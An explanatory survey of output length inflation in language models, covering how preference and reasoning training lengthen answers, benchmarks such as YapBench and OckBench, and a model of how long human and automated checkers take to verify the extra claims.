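# Output length inflation in language models and the cost of checking what they write

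## What models write and who has to check it

Output length inflation is the tendency of trained language models to write more than a question or task needs. A language model is a program that continues text. The chat assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and carry out work. Their answers often include a restatement of the question, background nobody asked for, caveats, and an offer of more help. The extra words cost money because companies charge for output by its length. They also take time, because whoever relies on the text has to read it and often has to verify it. This makes length a concern for AI safety as well as engineering, since people can only oversee a system whose work they have time to check.

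Take the question "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" An answer in 40 words might run:

> Jupiter is the largest planet in the solar system. It is a gas giant, the fifth planet from the Sun, and about 143,000 kilometres across at its equator. It has more than twice the mass of all the other planets combined.

An answer in 250 words might run:

> Great question! The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter. Often called the king of the planets, it is the fifth planet from the Sun and a truly remarkable world. Here are some key facts.
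>
> Jupiter is about 142,984 kilometres (88,846 miles) across at its equator, roughly 11 times wider than Earth, and about 1,300 Earths could fit inside it. Its mass is more than double that of all the other planets combined. It is a gas giant made mostly of hydrogen and helium, with no solid surface, and it has the shortest day of any planet, at about 9.9 hours. More than 100 officially recognised moons orbit it.
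>
> Its most famous feature is the Great Red Spot, a giant storm about as wide as Earth that has been raging for at least 400 years, with winds of 450 kilometres per hour. Galileo made the first detailed observations of Jupiter in 1610 with a homemade telescope. NASA's Juno spacecraft has studied Jupiter from orbit, and Europa Clipper, launched in October 2024, is on its way to the icy moon Europa.
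>
> It is worth noting that "largest" can mean different things, depending on whether you are thinking of diameter, volume or mass. Jupiter comes first on each of these measures. So, whichever way you look at it, Jupiter is the undisputed giant of our solar system! Would you like to know more about its moons, its storms or the spacecraft that have explored it? I would be happy to help.

Much of that padding is taken from real model replies. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) shows four models' replies to the same question. The reply from GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, was the single word "Jupiter". The replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2 added diameters in two units and comparisons with Earth, and DeepSeek's ended by calling Jupiter the king of the planets.

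How much of an answer needs checking depends on its use. Someone settling a pub quiz needs to check only the name, whichever version they read. A teacher who plans to print the text on a handout is responsible for the accuracy of all of it. The short version contains five claims, which the teacher could check in one encyclopedia entry, while the long version contains about twenty, covering moons, storms, telescopes and space missions, and would require several sources.

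Two of the twenty show why checking takes time. Gemini's figure of 1,300 Earths disagrees with NASA's *Jupiter*, which gives 1,000. A planet 11 times as wide as Earth has about 11 × 11 × 11, or 1,331, times the volume, so 1,300 is sound and NASA's figure looks like a rounder version of it. The teacher has spent several minutes confirming something the class never needed. DeepSeek's age for the Great Red Spot is a bigger problem because the evidence doesn't support it. According to AGU's *Jupiter’s Great Red Spot is not the same one Cassini observed* (2024), a study of historical observations found that the storm has lasted at least 190 years. The astronomer Cassini recorded a spot at the same latitude in 1665, but it was probably a different one, and even 1665 is less than 400 years ago. Borisov and colleagues, who were measuring length rather than checking the astronomy, describe the added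 material in these replies as correct. Their mistake is easy to make, because the unsupported claim came at the end of a list of sound ones and concerned a point nobody had raised.

### Tokens, and who reads them

Models read and write in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare ones are split into several. Cook's example in *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) is "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is four. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* has a similar estimate of 60 to 80 words per 100 tokens. The long Jupiter answer is therefore roughly 330 tokens and the short one a little over 50.

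A model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and what it has written so far, and samples one. The output ends when the model samples a special end token. The length therefore depends on which tokens the model samples and isn't set in advance, unless a user or developer imposes a limit. Any training that changes the probabilities can also change the length.

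The final answer is the text a model gives its user, who is usually the one who reads it. Many current models first write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which they work through the problem, trying approaches and abandoning some of them. The trace can be much longer than the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, includes a sample usage record in which 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. According to the guide, a trace normally runs from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

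Customers pay for all of the reasoning but see little of it. OpenAI hides the raw reasoning and supplies a summary on request. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace of a Claude model. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newest models return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic says it summarises partly to prevent misuse. Google also returns summaries and charges for the full thoughts behind them, according to its *Gemini thinking*. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its thinking in full, whereas the later Claude 4 models return a summary.

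Even a summary of a model's reasoning can be longer than the answer. OpenAI's guide gives an example for the question "What is the capital of France?", in which the summary has more than 70 words and the final answer has six. The summary includes plans to keep the answer brief and possibly add a hint of Parisian charm.

Few people read the full trace of a commercial model, and most of them work for the company that runs it, though anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its trace directly. The most important reader for safety is the monitor, a person or, more often at scale, another model that looks through traces for signs of error or misconduct. Monitoring requires a text that shows how the model arrived at its answer, whereas a customer wants an answer to use.

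Some final answers, such as computer programs, legal drafts and market reports, are work products that stay in use long after the conversation ends. An engineer has to approve new code before it goes live, and another may have to repair it two years later. A manager signs the market report. Some of these readers see only the work product, without the prompt or the trace to explain why a given paragraph or function is there.

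### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is not yet a good assistant. Given a question about planets, it may write four more quiz questions instead of answering, because such text often continues that way.

Developers then collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers, adjusting it until it gives them high probability. After this stage, the model answers questions in roughly the style and length of the examples.

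Preference training comes next. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, describe the standard procedure. It begins with a prompt and a pair of outputs. A rater, meaning a person or model whose judgments developers use to score or train a model, picks the better of the two. Tens of thousands of such choices go into training a separate reward model, which reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, R. The usual formula ties the scores to the choices:

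P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If the two outputs score the same, the formula predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the assistant from learning to write gibberish that happens to score well. Some methods leave out the reward model and update the assistant directly on the pairs.

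Preference data doesn't have to come from human annotators. Singhal and colleagues used three sets of preferences: one from human annotators, one from upvotes on Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), and one made by software. The software deliberately generated a worse output, for instance by adding an instruction to be unhelpful, and labelled it the loser without anyone comparing the two. When the researchers trained a small model with the human preferences, its average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

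Reasoning training replaces the rater's opinion with an automatic check. Developers give the model problems that a program can mark, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a coding task with a suite of tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, writing out a trace every time. The program marks each attempt right or wrong, and an update makes the model more likely to produce the kind of writing that led to right answers. In its simplest form, this procedure does not reward a trace for being easy to follow or worth reading.

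### The rater and the checker

A checker is a person or model who must decide whether a particular output can be relied on. The same person may also work as a rater, which involves comparing two outputs and recording which one they prefer. A rater's choice affects every later answer the model gives, but the rater doesn't have to rely on those answers. A checker has only one output, with nothing to compare it to, and any mistake they miss ends up in the handout they print or the code they merge.

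To a rater with a long queue of comparisons, the longer of the two Jupiter answers looks more generous, and the task doesn't require the rater to look up the age of a storm. If raters prefer the longer of two outputs even when the quality is equal (length bias), the reward model will score longer outputs higher and the assistant will learn to write them. The checker then bears the checking cost, which is the time or money it takes to judge an output to a stated level of reliability. This can happen without malice or stupidity on anyone's part, and raters who pick the longer answer are sometimes right because the detail is worth having. But a preference between two texts doesn't measure the hours that other people will later spend verifying the preferred one.

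### Excess length and justified length

Excess length is the part of an output beyond the shortest version that is still correct, clear and sufficient for the person or model that will use it. This definition adapts Borisov and colleagues' "minimal sufficient answer", the least a model can write while staying correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. Their minimal answer to the planet question is "Jupiter", which makes 39 of the 40 words in the short version excess. That is right for the pub quiz, but the teacher wanted something to print, so the definition has to name its reader.

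Plenty of extra length passes this test. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives two examples (OpenAI, 2025). A model breaks the guidelines if it is asked for the capital of France and leads up to Paris through French history, cuisine and art. It also breaks them if it is asked how many piano tuners work in Chicago and replies only that there are probably about 100. Readers can look up Paris in seconds, but they can't judge the estimate of 100 without seeing the assumptions behind it, such as the number of pianos and how many of them one tuner can service in a year. Including those assumptions makes the answer longer but quicker to check.

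The same reasoning applies to a mathematical proof, which may run for pages because the reader could not follow it if a step were missing. A citation makes a sentence longer but saves the reader a search. Users need a warning that two medicines interact dangerously, even if they didn't ask about it. The Model Spec counts it as a failure when a model asked to revise a whole file returns an abridged one for the user to fill in. By contrast, it objects to uninformative or redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money. Its examples include installation steps that the model gave one message earlier and stock disclaimers about there being no one-size-fits-all solution.

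A reasoning trace is harder to judge by this standard because writing out intermediate steps also helps the model reach a better answer. A passage that no monitor needs may still be useful for that reason. Length can also shift between the trace and the final answer. For hard problems where a model has no hidden trace to work in, the Model Spec accepts a final answer that looks like an inner monologue, on the grounds that avoiding errors matters more than directness.

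Borisov and colleagues concede that no universal standard for response length exists, so they revised or dropped any question on which their reviewers kept disagreeing about the minimal answer. They also plan to add tasks where detail helps, such as teaching, so that their test does not reward extreme brevity. Reviewers can agree on a minimal answer when it is the name of a capital city or a one-line command, but two competent reviewers of a forty-page report may never agree on which ten pages to cut.

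## Measuring how much longer an output is than it needs to be

Researchers tend to start measuring excess length with questions whose shortest sufficient answer is easy to agree on. They write that answer for each prompt, count how much longer the model's output is, and report the excess separately for each type of prompt, because a model that answers briefly when asked for a capital city can still write too much when asked for a shell command.

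### YapBench

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, applies this procedure to 304 English prompts of three types. Sixty contain almost no information, such as a row of punctuation, the word "help" or the number 42. The right response to these is a short request for clarification or a simple acknowledgement. Another 126 can be answered with a single fact, and 118 with one line of code, such as a command that searches a folder.

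The team wrote the minimal answers themselves, cutting each one until any further cut would have made it wrong or unclear. They then sent every prompt to 76 models, with no standing instructions and no earlier conversation, and counted the characters in the final answer. They left out reasoning traces and formatting marks. The score for a single prompt is

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

where L is the length of the model's answer and B the length of the minimal one. An answer shorter than the minimum scores zero.

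In one example from Borisov and colleagues, a user asks how to count the lines in a file. The minimal answer is the command `wc -l file.txt`, which has 14 characters including spaces. A wordier reply contains an explanation of the -l flag (60 characters), the command after the word "Run:" (19), and a description of what will appear on the screen (61). The two spaces between these parts bring the total to 142 characters, so the YapScore is 142 − 14 = 128. Borisov and colleagues give a length of 173 and a YapScore of 159 for the same reply, perhaps because the original had formatting that their table doesn't show.

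The models are ranked by an overall index, which is the average of a model's median scores on the three types of prompt. GPT-5's medians were 272.5, 8.5 and 21, so its index is 302 / 3, or 100.7. The table gives selected results in surplus characters, with 95% confidence ranges for the index.

| Rank | Model | Index | Vague input | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 ± 4.8 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
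| 2 | Kimi K2 | 44.7 ± 4.8 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 51.2 ± 20.6 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 86.8 ± 16.7 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 ± 28.9 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| 14 | GPT-5 | 100.7 ± 22.8 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| 21 | GPT-4o | 167.2 ± 16.6 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| 30 | Gemini 3 Pro | 226 ± 63.1 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| 68 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 ± 98.2 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
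| 76 | GLM-4.5 | 1,427 ± 487.2 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The gap between first and last is more than 60-fold, and a model from 2023 came first. The order in the middle is much less certain. For example, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 are five places apart, but their confidence ranges overlap.

The index also obscures differences between types of prompt that a user would notice. GPT-5 was the tersest of the 76 models on single facts but wrote about 270 surplus characters when the prompt was vague. GPT-4o replied briefly to vague prompts but put nearly 400 surplus characters around a line of code. Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect on the surplus length of the final answer. It barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's index, halved DeepSeek-V3.2's (from 426 to 215) and tripled Qwen-Plus's (from 267 to 800).

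A median doesn't show how long the worst replies are, as Borisov and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2's median surplus on factual questions was 303 characters, or about 50 words. But when asked who discovered penicillin, the model wrote more than 300 words, including a section on the Nobel Prize and a summary.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are right, on the grounds that any modern assistant can handle its easy questions. A model that named Saturn as the largest planet would still get a perfect score. The published ranking covers models only up to the end of 2025, but the team keeps a live leaderboard for newer ones.

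### What to count

Borisov and colleagues count characters because companies split text into tokens differently. Tokens are still the natural unit for a reasoning trace, since they determine the bill and the waiting time, and they apply equally to prose, code and algebra. They measure reading time less well, since "flugelhorn" takes four times as many tokens as "trumpet" but not four times as long to read.

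Word counts suit prose that a person will read from start to finish. They work badly for code, where `s.split()` counts as one word because it has no spaces, and for languages such as Chinese that don't put spaces between words.

In all of these units, a false sentence counts the same as a harmless extra sentence of equal length. Borisov and colleagues reproduce a 75-word reply from Grok 4.1 Fast to a question about the smallest planet in the solar system, for which the minimal answer is "Mercury". The reply gives Mercury's diameter as 4,879 km and Pluto's as 2,377 km, and then states that Pluto is larger.

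Counting separate factual claims, meaning statements that could be true or false on their own, comes closer to measuring the checker's work. The Mercury reply contains about eleven claims, and the question needed only one. However, it is hard to decide where one claim stops and the next begins. The reply's statement that the International Astronomical Union reclassified Pluto in 2006 could count as one claim or three (who did it, what they did and when). A claim count also leaves out padding such as compliments and offers of help, which the reader still has to get through.

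Excess code is usually measured in changed lines, because engineers review a list of the lines that a change adds or removes. If a one-line fix would have solved the problem and the model changed 40 lines, the surplus is 39. But re-indenting a file can change 300 lines without altering what the program does, and editing one line in a function that the whole program uses can break all of it. The count also leaves out any surrounding code that the reviewer may have to read to understand the edit.

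A researcher has to choose a unit of length that suits the reader: tokens for traces, words for prose, changed lines for code, and claims wherever accuracy is the concern. Reporting two of these units together would reveal most cases where one is misleading.

### Whether outputs are getting longer

The research group Epoch AI reported in *LLM responses to benchmark questions are getting longer over time* (2025) that average output length was growing about 2.2-fold a year for models without a reasoning trace and about five-fold a year for reasoning models. Reasoning models wrote roughly eight times as many tokens as models without a reasoning trace.

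Epoch's data cover models released between June 2023 and April 2025, on three fixed sets of questions: graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), the hardest level of the MATH collection of competition problems, and mock papers for the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 reproduces the slower rate. GPT-4 averaged 349 tokens on the MATH problems in June 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 1,300 on them 22 months later. That is a 3.7-fold increase, or about a doubling each year, and the ratio on the science questions is almost the same.

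The five-fold rate rests on much less data. Epoch's table has twelve reasoning models, all released within seven months. Between OpenAI's o1-preview and its o3, average output on the science questions rose from 2,990 tokens to 7,607, a rate of nearly five-fold a year. On the MATH problems, it fell from 3,640 tokens to 3,219.

These figures also measure length rather than excess length, since nobody wrote a minimal answer for comparison. GPT-4 solved 23% of the MATH problems and GPT-4.1 solved 83%, so at least some of the extra text was probably intermediate steps that led to correct answers. How much of the growth came from preference training or reasoning training is a separate question.

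Averaging models over different sets of benchmarks can make output length seem to grow faster than it does. Epoch's table has no AIME result for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3,812 tokens on AIME. Averaging every available result for each model gives a seven-fold increase between the two, but the increase is 3.7-fold on the two benchmarks that both models attempted. Adding a newer, harder benchmark to a series has the same effect, because models write more on harder problems.

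YapBench shows a much weaker trend in final answers. Across 57 models, Borisov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between their index and release date, with newer models scoring slightly higher. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation, and if there were no real trend, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur about 12% of the time. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Total output on hard problems grew quickly up to 2025, while surplus text in answers to easy questions may hardly have grown at all.

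By spring 2026, outputs were still getting longer at some companies but had become shorter at others. *OckBench* (Du, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics, coding and science problems, and a 2026 revision covers releases up to that spring. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,600 tokens per problem, and its successor, Opus 4.7, averaged 7,500 at nearly the same accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote less than a sixth as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and solved many more of the problems. Average output rose by about a fifth between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and by about a third between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1.

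Another year of five-fold growth would have taken o3's 7,600 tokens on the GPQA questions to about 38,000. On OckBench's science problems, whose sources include GPQA, GPT-5.5, from April 2026, averaged 12,000 tokens at its highest setting, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 91,000 at its highest. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but no single growth rate fits both models.

The pattern is steadier when models are compared at the same score. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog's summary of an Epoch analysis, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 reached the same score that December with 5 million. Newer models can need far fewer tokens to match earlier performance but still use more in total when users give them harder problems.

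### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Nobody knows how little working a given model needs to solve a problem, so researchers can't write a minimal reasoning trace the way they can write a minimal answer to a question about a capital city. They can instead compare two models that solve about the same share of the same problems. If one uses many more tokens, the problems evidently didn't require that many, at least for a model as good as the other.

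OckBench has 200 problems: 100 in mathematics, 60 in coding and 40 in science. Du and colleagues count the tokens in both the trace and the final answer. In their headline comparison, GPT-5.4 solved 82.0% of the problems with an average of 3,200 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 82.5% with an average of 83,600, about 26 times as many.

The typical gap is probably smaller, because Du and colleagues selected the problems on which models' output lengths varied most, and ran DeepSeek's model at its maximum effort but GPT-5.4 at medium.

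GPT-5.4's average length on the mathematics problems is also odd. It fell from 4,646 tokens at low effort to 3,235 at medium and 659 at high, although higher effort is meant to increase it. This may be because Du and colleagues count failed runs as wrong answers but leave them out of the average length, which would lower the average if the longest attempts failed. The gap doesn't depend on the comparison with GPT-5.4, though. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 83.0% of the problems with 7,500 tokens, about an eleventh of what DeepSeek's model used.

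Du and colleagues also combine accuracy and length in one score:

OckScore = accuracy − 10 × ln(1 + T / 10,000)

where accuracy is a percentage, T is the average number of tokens and ln is the natural logarithm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash loses 22.4 points for length and ends on 60.1, while GPT-5.4 loses 2.8 and ends on 79.2. The multiplier of 10 is a choice. Du and colleagues report that fitting it to the best available trade-offs would give about 20, and that values between 2 and 6 best match their expectations about which models in a family should rank higher. The separate accuracy and token figures are more informative than the score.

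Models with similar accuracy can have different problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on CogniLoad, a set of logic puzzles, with a limit of 32,768 tokens for prompt and output together. OpenAI's o4-mini got 76% right with an average of 6,232 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 75% right with 14,416. Gemini was usually correct when it finished, but it often hit the limit first. Its average therefore understates how much it would have written without the limit, and a higher limit might also have raised its accuracy. Many of the other models that gave few correct answers per token were not especially wordy, but finished their reasoning and got the answer wrong.

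To compare puzzles of different sizes, Kaiser and colleagues divide the tokens by the amount of work in the puzzle. They call the result verbalization overhead:

VO = T / W

T is the number of tokens and W is the number of units of work. A CogniLoad puzzle consists of a description of several people, a series of conditional changes to them and a question about one person's final state. W is the number of conditions in the puzzle plus the number of changes that affect that person. If a puzzle has 20 statements, each with two conditions and one change, and five of the statements apply to that person, W is 40 + 5 = 45. The models' average overhead ranged from 13.7 to 127.0 tokens per unit of work, so the least verbose model would write about 620 tokens on such a puzzle and the most verbose about 5,700.

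Few real tasks come with a count of their parts. As a substitute, Kaiser and colleagues rank a pool of models by correct answers per token and, for each problem, treat the output length of the highest-ranked model that solved it as the minimum. On the four benchmarks they tried, this ordered the models almost exactly as the proper counts did, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 1. The reference length depends on the pool, however, so adding a more concise model would make all the others look wordier.

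A model that is wordy on one kind of reasoning problem, such as logic puzzles, will probably be wordy on others, such as arithmetic. Across pairs of these benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.73 for overhead and only 0.34 for accuracy.

### Settings, hidden text and missing caveats

Many reasoning models let developers set the effort level, which can matter more than the choice of model. In Du and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 1,603 tokens at low effort and solved 75% of the problems. At medium effort it averaged 4,692 tokens and solved 86%, and at the highest setting it averaged 13,271 and solved 90%. A claim that one model is three times as wordy as another therefore means little without the effort setting for both.

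Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, matter much less. Du and colleagues ran several companies' tokenizers over one model's complete outputs and found that the token totals differed by at most 10%. A difference of that size could explain most of a 15% gap, but not an eleven-fold one.

Hidden traces are a bigger obstacle, because outsiders have to trust the token count that companies generally still report. Kaiser and colleagues intend their count to include reasoning but say it can miss hidden reasoning tokens. Even a reliable count doesn't show whether 10,000 tokens contained one careful derivation or the same failed attempt nine times. For the 12 models whose traces they could read, Kaiser and colleagues ran the text through zlib, a standard compression program, because repetitive text shrinks more. This detects repetition but doesn't show whether a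 step is correct or relevant.

The minimal answer can also be wrong for the reader. Borisov and colleagues give two minimal answers for the freezing point of water in Celsius, "0" in one table and "0°C" in another, a difference of two characters. It matters more when the minimal answer leaves out an explanation the reader needs. One of the YapBench examples of verbosity is Gemini 3 Pro's reply to a question about the world's largest desert. The model answered Antarctica and explained that low rainfall and snowfall, rather than heat or sand, make a place a desert. Many people expect the answer to be the Sahara, and some would think "Antarctica" alone was a mistake and look it up. YapBench would count the explanation as surplus, just like the unnecessary list of the three largest deserts that followed it.

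The same problem is more serious with commands. Some one-line Git commands permanently delete unsaved work, and a beginner who asks for one needs a warning that an experienced engineer would skip. One remedy is to write a minimal answer for each kind of reader and report how much longer the output is than each.

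## Working out what extra length costs the checker

A count of surplus characters, like YapBench's, doesn't show how much time the surplus takes from whoever checks the answer. Fifty words of compliments and offers of help delay a reader by about 13 seconds. Fifty words of new facts may contain half a dozen things to look up. A simple model of the time one answer takes keeps the two apart:

checking time = W / r + n × t

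W is the number of words, r is the reading speed in words per minute, n is the number of claims the checker has to verify, and t is the average time per claim. The value for r comes from Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies, which found that adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. The other inputs in the table are assumptions.

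| Answer | Words | Claims | Time per claim | Reading (min) | Verifying (min) | Total (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 4 | 2 min | 0.6 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
| Padded with filler | 600 | 4 | 2 min | 2.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Extended with new claims | 600 | 14 | 2 min | 2.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| Extended with evidence | 400 | 4 | 45 s | 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 |

The padded answer is four times as long as the short one but takes only 22% more time to check, because the checker only has to read the extra words. Ten new claims at the same length nearly triple the time. The answer with evidence is 250 words longer than the short one but takes about half as long to check, because a quoted passage or a page number saves the checker a search. Reading those 250 words takes about a minute, so they are worth including if they save more than 16 seconds on each of the four checks.

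The totals depend much more on t than on reading speed. Someone who reads 175 words a minute would need 31.4 minutes for the 14-claim answer instead of 30.5, but someone who needs three minutes per claim would need 44.5. The model also leaves out the work of finding the claims. A date is easier to overlook in a padded paragraph than in a two-line answer, so the figure for filler is probably too low.

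Checkers also miss errors. If an answer makes n claims, a share e of them is false, and the checker misses a share m of the false ones, then n × e × m errors get through on average. Suppose 5% of claims are false and a checker who looks up every claim still misses one false claim in five. With four claims per answer, 0.04 errors get through per answer, or one for every 25 answers. With 14 claims, the figure is 0.14, or about one for every seven answers.

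Putting a price on both time and errors gives a single figure:

expected cost = c × (W / r + n × t) + n × e × m × H

where c is the cost of a minute of the checker's time and H is the harm done by one missed error. At 50 cents a minute and $500 an error, the short answer costs about $24, of which $4 is time. The 14-claim answer costs about $85, of which $15 is time. For a pub quiz H is close to zero and time is nearly the whole cost, while for a drug dose time hardly matters.

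Many checkers can't take as long as the job requires. With a ten-minute limit, a checker can still check all four claims in the short answer. The 14-claim answer takes two and a half minutes to read, which leaves time for only three checks, so eleven claims go unchecked. The expected number of missed errors is then 11 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.01, or 0.58, compared with 0.04 for the short answer. A sensible checker would start with the claims that matter most, so many of the missed errors would be in details, but someone who signs the whole document is still responsible for them.

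### What a check costs in practice

Two minutes per claim was an assumption. Measured times range from about ten seconds to three minutes, depending on what counts as a claim and how easy the evidence is to find.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three AI systems write short biographies and paid freelancers to check them against Wikipedia. One group split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and another group marked each fact as supported or not. Depending on the system, the biographies averaged 111 to 155 words and 26 to 41 facts, or about one fact for every four words. Each biography cost $4 to check. At the freelancers' rates of $15 to $25 an hour, that pays for 10 to 16 minutes, or roughly 15 to 35 seconds per fact. Reading a biography of that length takes about 35 seconds, so nearly all the money paid for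 verification.

Those checks were quick because the facts were tiny and the checkers could compare many of them with a single Wikipedia page. Annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual test of factual accuracy, were faster still, labelling about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. That is enough time to compare a claim with something the checker already knows or has open, but rarely enough to search for a source.

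A more thorough check takes minutes per claim. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hired three professional annotators, who each judged the same 1,952 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. For each claim, an annotator read the question and the answer, looked through up to ten web pages that software had already found, and recorded a verdict with the passage behind it. The work took 294 hours, or three minutes per judgment, and each judgment cost $2.50. The average answer contained 11.3 claims, so one annotator would need about 34 minutes and $28 to check it. Using three annotators, as the team did, triples both figures.

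Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. Checking those alone would take less than nine minutes per answer, and checking the supplementary claims would take the other 25. Among claims that the annotators could mark true or false, about 22% were false in both groups, but the supplementary group was larger and so contained 172 of the 250 errors. The annotators went through the pages for another 29% of all claims and still couldn't reach a verdict. These error rates would overestimate those in most uses today, because the questions concerned misinformation and the answers came from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The split between direct answers and supplementary material may have changed less.

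Software can do the same work for much less. SAFE, an automated checker from 2024, splits an answer into atomic facts, runs five Google searches on each by default and has a language model judge the results. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares SAFE with the automated version of FActScore and with the paper's own tool, BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and searches Google once for any fact that Wikipedia doesn't support.

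| Tool | Agreement with human majority | Cost per response | Minutes per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (automated) | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

The times assume that the steps run one after another, so a company with enough machines could wait far less. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a faster replacement for the checker VeriScore. The component times in its table add up to 104 seconds for VeriScore and 23 for the replacement, a 4.5-fold speedup, although the text gives 6.6-fold. The gain is larger on long responses because VeriScore works through them sentence by sentence.

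BAFE checks a biography for 7 cents, about a sixtieth of what Min and colleagues paid people to do it. But 89% agreement on single facts means about four disputed verdicts in a biography with 35 facts, and nothing marks which ones they are. Automated checkers can also do worse on the claims that matter most. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones.

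Evidence can shorten a human check, as the fourth case in the cost model assumes. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking* (2025), crowd workers who judged statements from model-written summaries of the evidence took less time than those who read the full evidence, and performed about as well. The summaries saved time by being short, so evidence can also be longer than a checker needs. A checker who relies on a summary also has to trust that it matches the source.

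### Why later claims are less reliable

The cost model treats the share of false claims as fixed, but that share tends to rise as an answer gets longer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at requested lengths from 100 to 500 words. The share of facts that BAFE could support fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For texts on 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If facts are equally dense at every length, the 500-word texts contain five times as many facts as the 100-word texts, and between eight and nine times as many false ones.

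Min and colleagues had found that facts near the end of a biography were less reliable, and suggested that early mistakes might lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested this by planting an error in the first sentence, such as a birth date for Harrison Ford that was off by a year and a day, and letting the model continue. The rest of the biography was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left alone. They also found that a long preceding text did not by itself lower accuracy. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it wrote about several, which suggests that a model starts with the facts it can recall most reliably and then moves on to less reliable ones.

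A user who asks for 500 words where 100 would do therefore gets extra claims drawn from the model's weaker knowledge. These claims take as long to check as the first ones, and a larger share of them are wrong.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Extra text can also affect how many errors a checker misses. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right after reading its explanation. In the experiment that varied length, 179 participants saw three versions of the explanation. The shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in a median of nine words. The short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115.

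Participants' confidence rose at each step, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, a difference too small to count as evidence that length made people worse. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure, so they contained useful information about reliability that participants did not get from the explanations.

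Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the questions, and those who judged trivia answers were told not to look anything up. The experiment therefore concerns the impression a text makes, which matters most for readers who don't check. It also suggests a remedy other than shortening the text. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that shows "I am not sure" when the model's internal probability is low and "I am sure" when it is high. With these phrases, participants' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the models' default explanations.

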